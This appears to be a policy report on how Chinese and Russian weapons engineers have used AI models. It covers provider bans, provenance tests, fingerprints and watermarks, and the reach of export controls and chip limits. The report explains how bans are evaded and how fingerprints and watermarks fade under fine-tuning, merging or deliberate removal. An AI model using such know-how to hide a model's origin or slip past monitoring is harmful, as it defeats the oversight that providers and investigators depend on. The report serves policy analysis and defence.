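Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases and used what it learned to improve its filters. In the directed-energy case, it also began watching for related accounts. But banned users keep what Claude produced, and they can try to come back. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second set of accounts. A three-person team has fewer resources than Alibaba, but it can buy access from the same kind of reseller. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the three Chinese weapons users returned.

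Besides using Claude, the user planning attacks on air defences ran a model on an internal network and connected the targeting software to it. Anthropic doesn't name the model. No provider could see what the user asked it, and the ban from Claude didn't affect it. The user lost Claude's capable help with programming but may still have had a working assistant, much as the engineers in northern Yemen kept their offline simulation toolkit.

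Detection also depends partly on luck. Anthropic would not have seen the probable PLA user's surveillance data from Chengdu if that user had run Kimi's published weights on a local machine instead of using Moonshot's service.

### What is left to watch once weights are public

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can record the internet address behind a download and, for models that require a login, the account. Either may belong to an intermediary. The site also has no record of later copies. A contractor can download DeepSeek once and install it for fifty customers, who can pass it on by hard disk. Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, in China, where foreign investigators have little power to demand records. Even a complete list of downloaders would be mostly civilians and wouldn't show how anyone used the model.

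Papers and tenders are useful only while the military is willing to publish them, and the tenders that CSET collected have already gone offline.

Captured hardware can reveal a vision model on board a drone. It provides much less evidence of whether a language model helped to write the guidance code, because the wreck would contain the code but not the model. The code probably wouldn't carry a recognisable watermark either. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the watermark has a negligible effect on working code, although it can appear in programmers' comments. Compiling the program to run on a chip normally removes those comments.

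Intelligence agencies can do more, since they can intercept messages, recruit insiders or break into a network. But they seldom publish what they find, so the public has to take their conclusions largely on trust.

### Comparing weights and comparing answers

If investigators obtain a model, they can use a provenance test to check whether it derives from another model. This matters when a supplier has renamed someone else's work.

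The most direct method is to compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, while models trained separately have unrelated weights in the same positions. A developer can hide a match by rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so some tests examine how the model processes text instead. *AttnDiff* (2026) feeds a model pairs of prompts that differ by one word and records the change in its attention, which is how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. Related models should show similar changes. The paper tests this method on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, after modifications that include fine-tuning, merging and distillation.

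Other tests need only the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent the same random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and counted how often both continued with the same token. They avoided prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model completes the same way. The agreement rate for T prompts is

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T

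A high rate of agreement alone proves little, because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The researchers therefore measured how often the suspect model agreed with a group of unrelated models. If it matched Llama on 60% of prompts and never matched an unrelated model on more than 40%, chance would be a poor explanation.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs that the test flagged were parent and child, and it found 80% to 90% of all such pairs. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, while the PLA has asked for models of 32 and 70 billion in its tenders. The researchers also expect the test to lose power after heavy fine-tuning, and they didn't try it against a developer who knew about it and was hiding a model's origin.

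### Fingerprints that a developer plants

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it, before release, to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. Such fingerprints differ greatly in how well they last:

- *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning completely erased one older type, Chain&Hash. KinGuard's own fingerprint still worked nearly 100% of the time after the researchers merged the marked model with another, which means blending the two sets of weights.
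- The fingerprint in *FPEdit* (2025) worked 99% to 100% of the time while the unmarked model made up no more than a fifth of the blend. At 30%, the success rate fell to 58%.
- *ForgetMark* (2026) describes a fingerprint that resisted merging but faded as fine-tuning continued.

Results for the same fingerprint can also conflict. *DNF* (2026) reports that an older type called IF still worked every time after two more rounds of fine-tuning, while *KinGuard* found it unreliable. *DNF* used 5,000 examples in each round, and one of *KinGuard*'s datasets had 52,000, so the amount of retraining may explain some of the difference.

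The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists fine-tuning, compression, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging as ways to attack a fingerprint. Fine-tuning and compression are also ordinary steps in preparing a model to run on a military network, so an army could erase a fingerprint without knowing it was there.

### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

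Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning, because the student never contained the teacher's weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared a student with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version has become much better at predicting one teacher's text, and not other models' text, it probably trained on that teacher's outputs:

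score = (old version's error on the teacher's text) − (new version's error on the same text)

In controlled tests, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, but it needed the comparison with the old version. When the researchers measured only how well the finished student predicted each teacher's text, they never identified the right teacher if it was Qwen or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

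The test works on student models with a single teacher. A Chinese laboratory may have used several teachers, and may have had one model rewrite another's answers. The test also requires the student's output probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student, which are often available for open-weight models. When Rawat and colleagues tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match among the candidate teachers was DeepSeek-R1. If that is right, Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on the outputs of another Chinese laboratory's model.

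Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, instead trained some comparison models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on the correct answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. Their test identified every distilled model at a setting that should wrongly flag 2% of models not distilled from the teacher, but they tried only one teacher and one kind of student. Identifying the particular texts a student learned from is harder. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports finding 47% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

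### Watermarks that persist in a student

A provider can make distillation easier to prove by watermarking its model's text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few words determine a list of favoured next words, which the model chooses a little more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student model trained on such text picks up some of the same preferences.

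Suppose the key favours a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, so that an unrelated model would use favoured words 25% of the time by chance. An investigator collects 1,000 words from a suspect model and finds 300 favoured ones, where chance would give about 250. The variance is 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 187.5, so

z = (300 − 250) / √187.5 = 3.65

By the usual approximation, an unrelated model would score this high about once in 8,000 tests. The chance that the suspected model wasn't distilled also depends on how likely distillation was before the test, so it can't be read directly from this figure.

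Student models usually pick up only a faint trace of the watermark, which takes more text to detect. If the suspect model used favoured words 25.5% of the time instead of 30%, the investigator would need about 100,000 words to reach the same z-score. Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens when they could see only a model's outputs. They also had to ignore repeated phrases, because counting them made the test falsely indicate, with near certainty, that a model had trained on watermarked text.

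With access to the model's weights, researchers could detect the trace when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark, with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of such a result arising by chance. With only the model's outputs, they needed about 10%. A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised that probability from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^8, which is still very strong evidence.

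That was a favourable setting, and the method often failed in a larger study two years later. In *Watermark Basins*, a paper from Meta, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 student models on a watermarked teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the older test detected 29% of the students under the easiest form of watermark and 1.3% under the hardest. Their own test detected 79% and 45%. It calculates how a small reference model would have to change to produce the suspect model's text, then checks whether that change fits the teacher's real watermark key better than 999 decoy keys.

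Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, 20 of which learned from the watermarked teacher. In the hardest setting, the new test would find about nine of the 20 and wrongly flag about one other model. The older test would probably find none of the 20.

Chang and colleagues also found conditions in which their test fails:

- It did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the watermark. They used only 1,900 examples, far fewer than Sander and colleagues, which may be why the earlier study did better with a small share.
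- It caught students when it asked them about mathematics, the subject they had learned from the teacher, but almost never through ordinary conversation. An investigator has to guess which skill a laboratory copied.
- Further fine-tuning on general reasoning text reduced it to chance. Reinforcement learning and mild compression did little harm.

Fine-tuning is a particular problem in military cases because a contractor that tunes a distilled model on its own documents may hide the watermark by accident. But when the researchers had the weights and the original training text, they could still detect most of the fine-tuned distilled models.

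Claude's watermark came too late for the campaigns Anthropic has made public. The company announced it on 14 August 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the counts in its September report end in July. Models trained on exchanges from those campaigns probably carry no Claude watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models too, but warns that six of them may not carry the mark reliably when a customer changes certain settings. One of the six is Opus 4.6, which Alibaba had targeted.

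The watermark is also weakest in text where only one word is correct, such as code and exact facts, and code is among the things Chinese laboratories most wanted. The written reasoning around the code leaves more room for a watermark. Cheung describes a paper by researchers from the PLA's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University on removing a watermark while keeping the abilities a student model learned from its teacher model.

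These dates make a claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent harder to assess. He said in July 2026 that the government was finding watermarks on "many of the Chinese models", according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. His quoted remarks include no evidence. He may have meant another company's watermark, or used the word loosely for signs such as a model calling itself Claude.

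### Why closed networks defeat these tests

Every provenance test needs either a model's weights or its outputs. Outsiders can get neither from a model on a closed military network, because the weights are stored on the army's own disks and requests never leave that network. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that access is a problem even in civilian audits. One of its methods requires access to a model's internal workings, and the other requires asking the model questions similar to those used in the distillation.

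A screenshot or a few leaked answers wouldn't be enough for Chang and colleagues' test either, since they used about a million tokens from each suspect model.

Investigators might obtain a model by capturing a computer, getting a copy from an insider, or buying a contractor's product. By testing it, they could perhaps establish that a military assistant with a Chinese brand name was built on Qwen. But these tests show only where a model came from. To learn whether a unit used it to design missiles or to schedule leave, investigators would need its saved conversations or an account from someone who had used it.

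A drop in reported cases would be hard to interpret because nobody can monitor how open-weight models are used. If Anthropic reports fewer weapons cases next year, its filters may have deterred people, or the same engineers may have switched to open-weight models.

### What have bans on military use achieved?

The terms of use for closed models haven't stopped every weapons engineer from using them, but they give a provider clear grounds to act when it finds one. For instance, OpenAI's policies forbid national-security and intelligence work without the company's approval, according to Cheung.

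Bans in the licences of open-weight models have achieved much less. Meta's ban didn't stop the ChatBIT researchers, who named Llama in their paper, and Meta doesn't appear to have sued anyone. A case against a PLA institute would have to succeed in a Chinese court to have much practical effect.

A licence may have more influence on a company that sells abroad and worries about lawsuits or its reputation. Nikolić and colleagues designed their provenance test partly to help developers enforce licence terms against such companies. Bans also give researchers a reason not to name their base model, which deprives outsiders of one of their best sources of information.

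Most military users can now choose models whose licences don't restrict military use, so there is no licence breach to detect. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, both standard software licences.

### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

Providers could catch more weapons projects by keeping logs longer, linking more accounts and having staff read more conversations, but nearly all the people affected would be innocent. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are designing weapons, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 1,000. It would flag 90 weapons designers and about 100,000 other people. The company would then have to either read private conversations to tell them apart or close accounts on weak evidence. Further automated checks would reduce the number of innocent people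 flagged, but defence journalists, arms-control researchers and aerospace engineering students would still be among the hardest to clear.

The logs are sensitive. The traffic that Chinese companies forwarded to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Anthropic had access to these exchanges and could describe them, and so could anyone who stole the logs or obtained them by court order. Checking customers' identities would make resellers' work harder, but it would also create another store of personal data.

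Watermarks intrude less on users' privacy. Anthropic says Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. A watermark in a weapons document could therefore show that Claude had probably helped to write it, but not whose account had produced it.

Closer monitoring gives users with secrets another reason to move to open-weight models. The most careful military users would probably leave first, while ordinary customers stayed and lost some privacy.

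### Relying on one company's evidence

Most of the detailed public evidence of language models being used in weapons engineering comes from Anthropic. News coverage adds little independent confirmation. AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) properly presents the cases "as alleged by Anthropic". Outsiders can't read Anthropic's logs, and even Anthropic couldn't establish who employed several of the users.

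Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to read its report with caution. But Anthropic also admits in it that its filters let weapons work through and that its ban on users in China and Russia didn't keep them out. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have left these failures out.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem than their accuracy. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, so the six weapons cases can't show how common such work is. Three of the six come from China, but China doesn't necessarily account for half of all misuse. The cases also can't show whether weapons engineers prefer Claude to ChatGPT or Gemini, because the other providers haven't published comparable accounts of weapons engineering.

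The same gap exists for biological weapons. According to Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, Anthropic said when it published its report that no company had yet made public any evidence of possible misuse of its models to develop such weapons. Other providers may have found similar projects and not disclosed them, or they may not have looked as hard.

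## Do export controls and sanctions reach model weights?

Investigators could prove that a Russian drone maker had built on a particular American model and still find that nobody had broken an export rule. American export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods, but they exclude nearly everything a company has published for anyone to read or download. For almost two years the regulations also controlled model weights, but they exempted published ones. The government never enforced this control and repealed it in November 2026.

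### What counts as an export

Two American agencies run the main controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department covers weapons, and technical data about them, under stricter rules known as ITAR. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with its own code. An item that isn't on the list usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a buyer restricted by name, or is meant for a forbidden use. Rules that depend on who will use an item, and for what, are called end-use controls.

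A company can export software or knowledge without shipping anything. BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export". The chip industry association SEMI (2026) lists phone calls, factory tours and posting non-public data on the internet among the ways this can happen.

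In opinions going back to 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said that renting out computing power is not an export. It has also said that letting foreigners use a program on an American server is not an export, provided they can't download it and don't receive code or controlled technology. On this view, a company exports its model's weights if it sends them to Moscow, but usually not if it only answers questions from Moscow on its own server.

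### The exemption for published material

The regulations don't apply to weights posted openly on Hugging Face. If they did, posting weights there would amount to exporting them everywhere at once. Under section 734.7, software or information is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and putting it on an open website is enough. With a few exceptions, published material is not "subject to" the regulations, so neither the licence requirement nor the end-use controls apply. A company may therefore publish weights even if it expects a Chinese military laboratory to download them.

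Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) says that "many" open-weight models qualify, depending on their licences. A developer that forbids users to share the weights may not have published them in the legal sense. A ban on military use, like Meta's, probably doesn't remove the exemption, because it limits what people do with the weights rather than whether they can share them.

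BIS can also narrow the exemption. Since 2020 it has controlled ready-to-print files for 3D-printed guns, even if they are already online. ITAR has its own exclusion for public information, but the State Department holds that controlled weapons data stays controlled if someone posts it without permission. A company that trained a model on such data and published the weights could therefore be breaking the law, although the publisher of a general-purpose model would not be.

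### The one direct control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the control list, under the code 4E091. BIS could adjust this threshold.

Fine-tuning counted towards the total, as WilmerHale explains, but it would rarely have pushed a model over the threshold. The fine-tuning run calculated earlier needs about one thirteen-millionth of that amount.

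Exporters of covered weights would have needed a licence for every destination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would normally have approved exports to a group of close allies and refused the rest. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the rule also applied to some weights that foreigners had trained abroad. It also describes a warning to American cloud companies about training advanced models for the US subsidiaries of foreign firms and then handing over the weights.

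The AI Diffusion rule exempted published weights and, within limits, models derived from them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that a foreign developer that trained an advanced model on American-controlled chips could therefore escape the rule by publishing the weights. This is the wrong incentive for preventing military copying, because it rewards developers for making their models available to every army.

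The threshold would also have missed capable models. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3% of the computation set as the threshold, so the rule would not have covered the model even if DeepSeek had kept the weights closed. A distilled model can fall further below the threshold than its abilities suggest, because the teacher model's developer has already done much of the computation.

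Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined whether BIS had followed the proper procedure. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that it was too early to review the planned repeal, but considered the instruction not to enforce to be itself a rule of the kind that agencies must submit to Congress.

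The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 (91 FR 74970). Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that the rule "has never been enforced". Most of the new regulation concerns chips and cloud computing, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it removes code 4E091. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) adds that it also removes the claim over foreign-made weights and the definition of "model weights".

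The repeal did not affect the documented military users. The models they are known to have used were either published or reached through a provider's service, and the rule had restricted neither kind of access.

### What governs closed weights now

Closed weights no longer have their own export classification, but US export regulations still cover them. An American company would need a licence to send unpublished weights to Iran or North Korea, because of the embargoes, or to a buyer on the Entity List, which includes many Chinese military institutes.

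The end-use controls are uneven. For Russia, the rule on military users covers any item subject to the regulations. The equivalent rule for China covers only specified items, although a separate rule on military intelligence covers everything. Subsidiaries are another gap. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

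BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter. The letter required a licence before the company could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Willison 2026), after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

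An article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls this the first time Washington had applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. It also notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day for anyone to download.

The letter's legal basis was weak. *Harvard Law Review* points out that Commerce cited the rule on military intelligence, which covers a defined set of countries, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also had to treat use of a model as a "release" of the technology inside it. But a person who asks Claude a question never sees its weights, and BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to the essay, Commerce probably could not have used code 4E091 instead, because it had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in 2025. The code was still in the regulations that June, but Commerce could hardly have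 relied on it after telling exporters to ignore it.

A weak legal argument for the controls might still succeed in court. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on AI and American export law, expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the letter on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

### Help, answers and distillation

The law is much stricter about helping a foreign military than about publishing a model. Under ITAR, an American who helps foreigners design or build a weapon provides a "defence service" and needs the State Department's permission, even if all the information comes from public sources. An American engineer who tuned a published model for a Russian missile designer could therefore commit a crime without exporting anything controlled. A separate BIS rule forbids Americans to support certain missile and military-intelligence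 work abroad without a licence, whether or not a controlled item is involved.

A model's answers may also be exports. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information controlled under ITAR and the BIS rules. Neither the State Department, which administers ITAR, nor BIS had issued guidance on the problem when the article appeared. If Claude wrote new guidance software for the engineers in northern Yemen, some of that code might count as controlled weapons data, and Anthropic would have sent it abroad without a licence. The rules assume that exporters know what they are sending and who will receive it, but a provider with millions of users, some of whom hide their identity, often knows neither.

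No export rule clearly forbids distillation, since the original model's weights never cross a border. The US Commerce Department could argue that access to a model counts as a release because users can distil it. *Harvard Law Review* finds a close parallel in ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not the machine-readable version, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't count as a release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't either.

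Commerce's argument would also imply that Anthropic, the victim, violated export controls. The exporter is whoever sends the item, so if Claude's answers released the model to Alibaba, Anthropic would have exported it without a licence. Alibaba might be liable for causing the violation.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a single answer from a model is controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory would fit a request for missile software, but it does not fit well with the millions of ordinary programming and reasoning exercises that Chinese laboratories collected. American companies have to rely mainly on their terms of service and on fraud and trade secret law for those.

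### Sanctions and "informational materials"

The Treasury Department enforces most American sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers act, IEEPA. These sanctions can forbid nearly any dealing with a listed person, including free services, so they appear to reach further than export controls. But the Berman Amendment of 1988 stops the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials". Congress had books, films and recordings in mind when it passed the amendment.

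Whether weights belong in that category is unsettled. *Harvard Law Review* says that Fable and its outputs arguably do, and Legion Legaltech made the same argument in its lawsuit. A published file that anyone can copy resembles a book in some ways, but people download weights to run a model, not to read them.

The exemption protects only material that already exists. Under the Treasury's rules, an American publisher may sell a finished book to a sanctioned buyer but may not write one to order. By analogy, a site that lets a sanctioned institute download finished weights has a reasonable defence, but a company that fine-tuned a model for the institute would not. The Treasury's Russia sanctions also restrict some cloud-based services, which makes hosted access riskier than a download.

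### European, international and Chinese rules

Most Western control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. Each state applies the lists through its own law. The lists exclude software and technology in the public domain, in wording close to that of the American rules, and as of 2025 they had no entry for the weights of general-purpose language models. A model tuned specifically for a listed weapon might fall under the entry for that weapon's software. Adding an entry for weights would require the consent of every member, including Russia.

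The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 follows the Wassenaar lists and repeats the exclusion. It also controls unlisted items destined for military production in a country under an arms embargo. This end-use control clearly covers Russia, but China is a harder case because the European embargo there rests on a political declaration. Britain has similar rules and in 2022 added China to the countries covered by its military end-use control. These rules could stop a European company from sending a custom model to an arms maker, but they are poorly suited to a public download, which has no particular recipient. The EU's sanctions on Russia go further on services and have covered certain AI services since October 2025.

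China has the legal means to stop its companies from publishing weights. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and lets the government demand a licence for unlisted exports that might endanger national security. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of restricted technologies has also included some AI techniques, such as personalised content recommendation. The government hasn't used either to end the open releases.

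The Chinese government may not have decided whether to restrict open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a July 2026 speech, but also for security and "controllability". Some observers took the call for openness as a commitment to open weights. Webster reads the two calls together, as the government's usual insistence on both development and security even where they conflict.

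### From publication to a drone maker

Export controls and sanctions have little reach once a model's weights are public. In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a general-purpose model, a Russian research institute downloads it, and a Russian contractor fine-tunes it for a drone maker.

| Step | American publisher | Chinese publisher |
|---|---|---|
| The company posts the weights | No breach; publication takes them outside the BIS rules | No breach of the BIS rules, even if the company used American chips; no known breach of Chinese law |
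| The institute downloads them | No export breach; if the institute is under US sanctions, an American host relies on the unsettled exemption for informational materials | The same on an American site; on a Chinese site, no rule stands in the way |
| The contractor fine-tunes them | No export breach; perhaps a breach of the model's licence | No export breach; often no licence restriction either |

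The United States can still punish the Russian contractor by freezing any assets within its reach and threatening banks that deal with it. But the United States can do this to anyone who supports Russia's arms industry, even if they have broken no rule. If the contractor used smuggled Nvidia chips, the supplier of those chips probably did break a rule.

The answer in the American case would change if the company emailed the institute an unpublished version. It would then need a licence, because the military end-use rule for Russia covers any item subject to the regulations. If one of the company's engineers advised the drone maker by phone, that would probably be an unlicensed defence service.

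Export controls and sanctions are harder to apply to the Chinese publisher. The US Entity List, which includes Z.ai, restricts what others may send to a listed company but doesn't stop that company from publishing. If the publisher's engineers helped the drone maker, Washington could sanction them, but no UN measure forbids such help to Russia. The UN arms embargo on North Korea does cover technical assistance, so China would have to stop its engineers from tuning a model for a North Korean missile programme. Nobody has tested whether a public upload that North Koreans happen to download counts as assistance, but it seems unlikely to.

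### Where controls could still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only at the right chokepoints. The invented case illustrates this. The law can act when a known company is deciding whether to publish a model, when someone supplies chips or hosted access, and when an engineer gives direct help. Between the upload of the weights and their use in the drone, nobody applies for a licence that a government could refuse.

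Publication is the most important of these points, and American law leaves it open, as the Trump administration has mostly wanted. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, opposed export controls on open-weight models in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release, but expressly created no licensing requirement. The review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

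A future government that tried to require a license to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge. American courts have held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights less well, because even their developers can't read most of what they encode. But researchers study published weights and build on them, much as they do with published code. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it could still let the government regulate what they do, as courts have done with some software.

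Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. This is prudent, because a court could strike down a scheme without them. Under American law, requiring a licence before someone speaks is a prior restraint, and courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. Since *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has generally required the government to decide quickly under such schemes and to bear the burden of going to court, where a judge must rule promptly. An export agency used to secret letters and open-ended reviews would have to work quite differently.

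Moonshot, which publishes Kimi from Beijing, couldn't claim First Amendment protection, but American readers might, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive foreign publications. The US government could therefore face a First Amendment case if it tried to stop Americans from downloading Kimi, yet it has no legal means of stopping a Russian institute from downloading the model from a Chinese site.

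## Do limits on chips and cloud computing still matter when models can be copied?

The United States has more control over the hardware used to train and run models than over published weights. A few American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the fastest AI chips, and the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Copying seems to undermine this policy, because training is the expensive part of making a frontier model. A laboratory that distils a closed model, or an army that downloads an open-weight one, gets much of the benefit after someone else has paid for the training.

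The strength of this objection depends on how much computing power the copier still has to find.

### What training, copying and running a model take

The earlier rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token of training, gives the rough estimates below. The first row is for a training run of any design, and the others are for a model like DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The estimates assume Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, running at a third of its rated 990 trillion operations per second. They also assume a price of $2 per chip-hour, the figure DeepSeek used when it estimated the cost of V3.

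| Task | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 84 million | $170 million |
| Train DeepSeek V3 from scratch | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Train a student on 151 billion tokens of a teacher's text | 3.4 × 10^22 | 28,000 | $56,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, ten rounds | 3.8 × 10^23 | 320,000 | $640,000 |
| Run 10,000 agents for a year | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $4.5 million |

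DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, so the estimation method works in at least that case. Training one of today's leading models probably takes at least 10^26 operations, enough to occupy 35,000 H100s for 100 days. The estimates leave out staff and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

Distillation appears to take far less computation. Training on the 151 billion tokens, the low estimate of what Alibaba collected from Claude, would take about 1% of the computation used to train V3. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the answers themselves would cost $1.5 million, which is more than the cost of training on them, but the provider's own chips would generate them.

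### Why a copier still needs chips

A laboratory can download a base model to use as the student in distillation, but if it wants a better base model than the ones it can download, it has to do a training run at least as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

The next step, reinforcement learning, takes more computation than training on the teacher's text. Suppose a laboratory has its model try each of 100,000 problems 64 times, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 128 billion tokens. Each token takes two operations per parameter to write and six to learn from, so ten such rounds would need about 11 times as much computation as the distillation in the table. Training an agent can take far more, because one attempt at a long programming job may use millions of tokens.

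Running the model can eventually take as much computing as training it. The agents in the table each process 10 million tokens a day, mostly by rereading files and their own earlier work. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need 260 chips running all year. The real number could be several times higher because reading the weights from memory slows the chips down. Software that saves and reuses earlier calculations can reduce the number. A company with millions of customers needs far more chips. When DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude, they also moved some of that computing to Anthropic's hardware.

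A copy also goes out of date, so the laboratory has to collect new answers each time the American models improve.

Copying therefore weakens chip controls most against a user who needs one good model for a small staff, and much less against a company trying to stay near the frontier and serve a large market. Chinese laboratories trail the best public American models by only about three months, so the controls haven't kept them far behind. But some of their computing power came from smuggled chips and data centres abroad, and nobody can observe how they would have done with unrestricted access.

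### American chips in Chinese military tenders

The PLA has asked for American chips directly. McFaul and Bresnick describe hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, for both restricted and unrestricted products. They give details of three:

- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s for its research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling.
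- In July 2025 another request specified a server with Nvidia H20s, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system".
- In July 2024 a unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

The sixteen H100s are more than the laboratory needed just to run its two models. Together, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B take up about 204 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would fit on three of the chips. The laboratory may have wanted the others for fine-tuning or for the simulations.

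A core-hour is one hour on one core of an ordinary processor, so the third request was for about a year's work from 18 servers with 64 cores each. The unit would have accepted the V100, a 2017 chip too slow to fall under the 2022 controls, so the request doesn't prove that it needed a restricted chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, and the military supplier 100 Trust relies mainly on Huawei processors. If AI-related tenders continued at the rate of 2023 and 2024, a few hundred requests for American hardware would be only a few per cent of the total.

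The requests show that some PLA units are interested in American chips, but not how many chips the units received. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of use.

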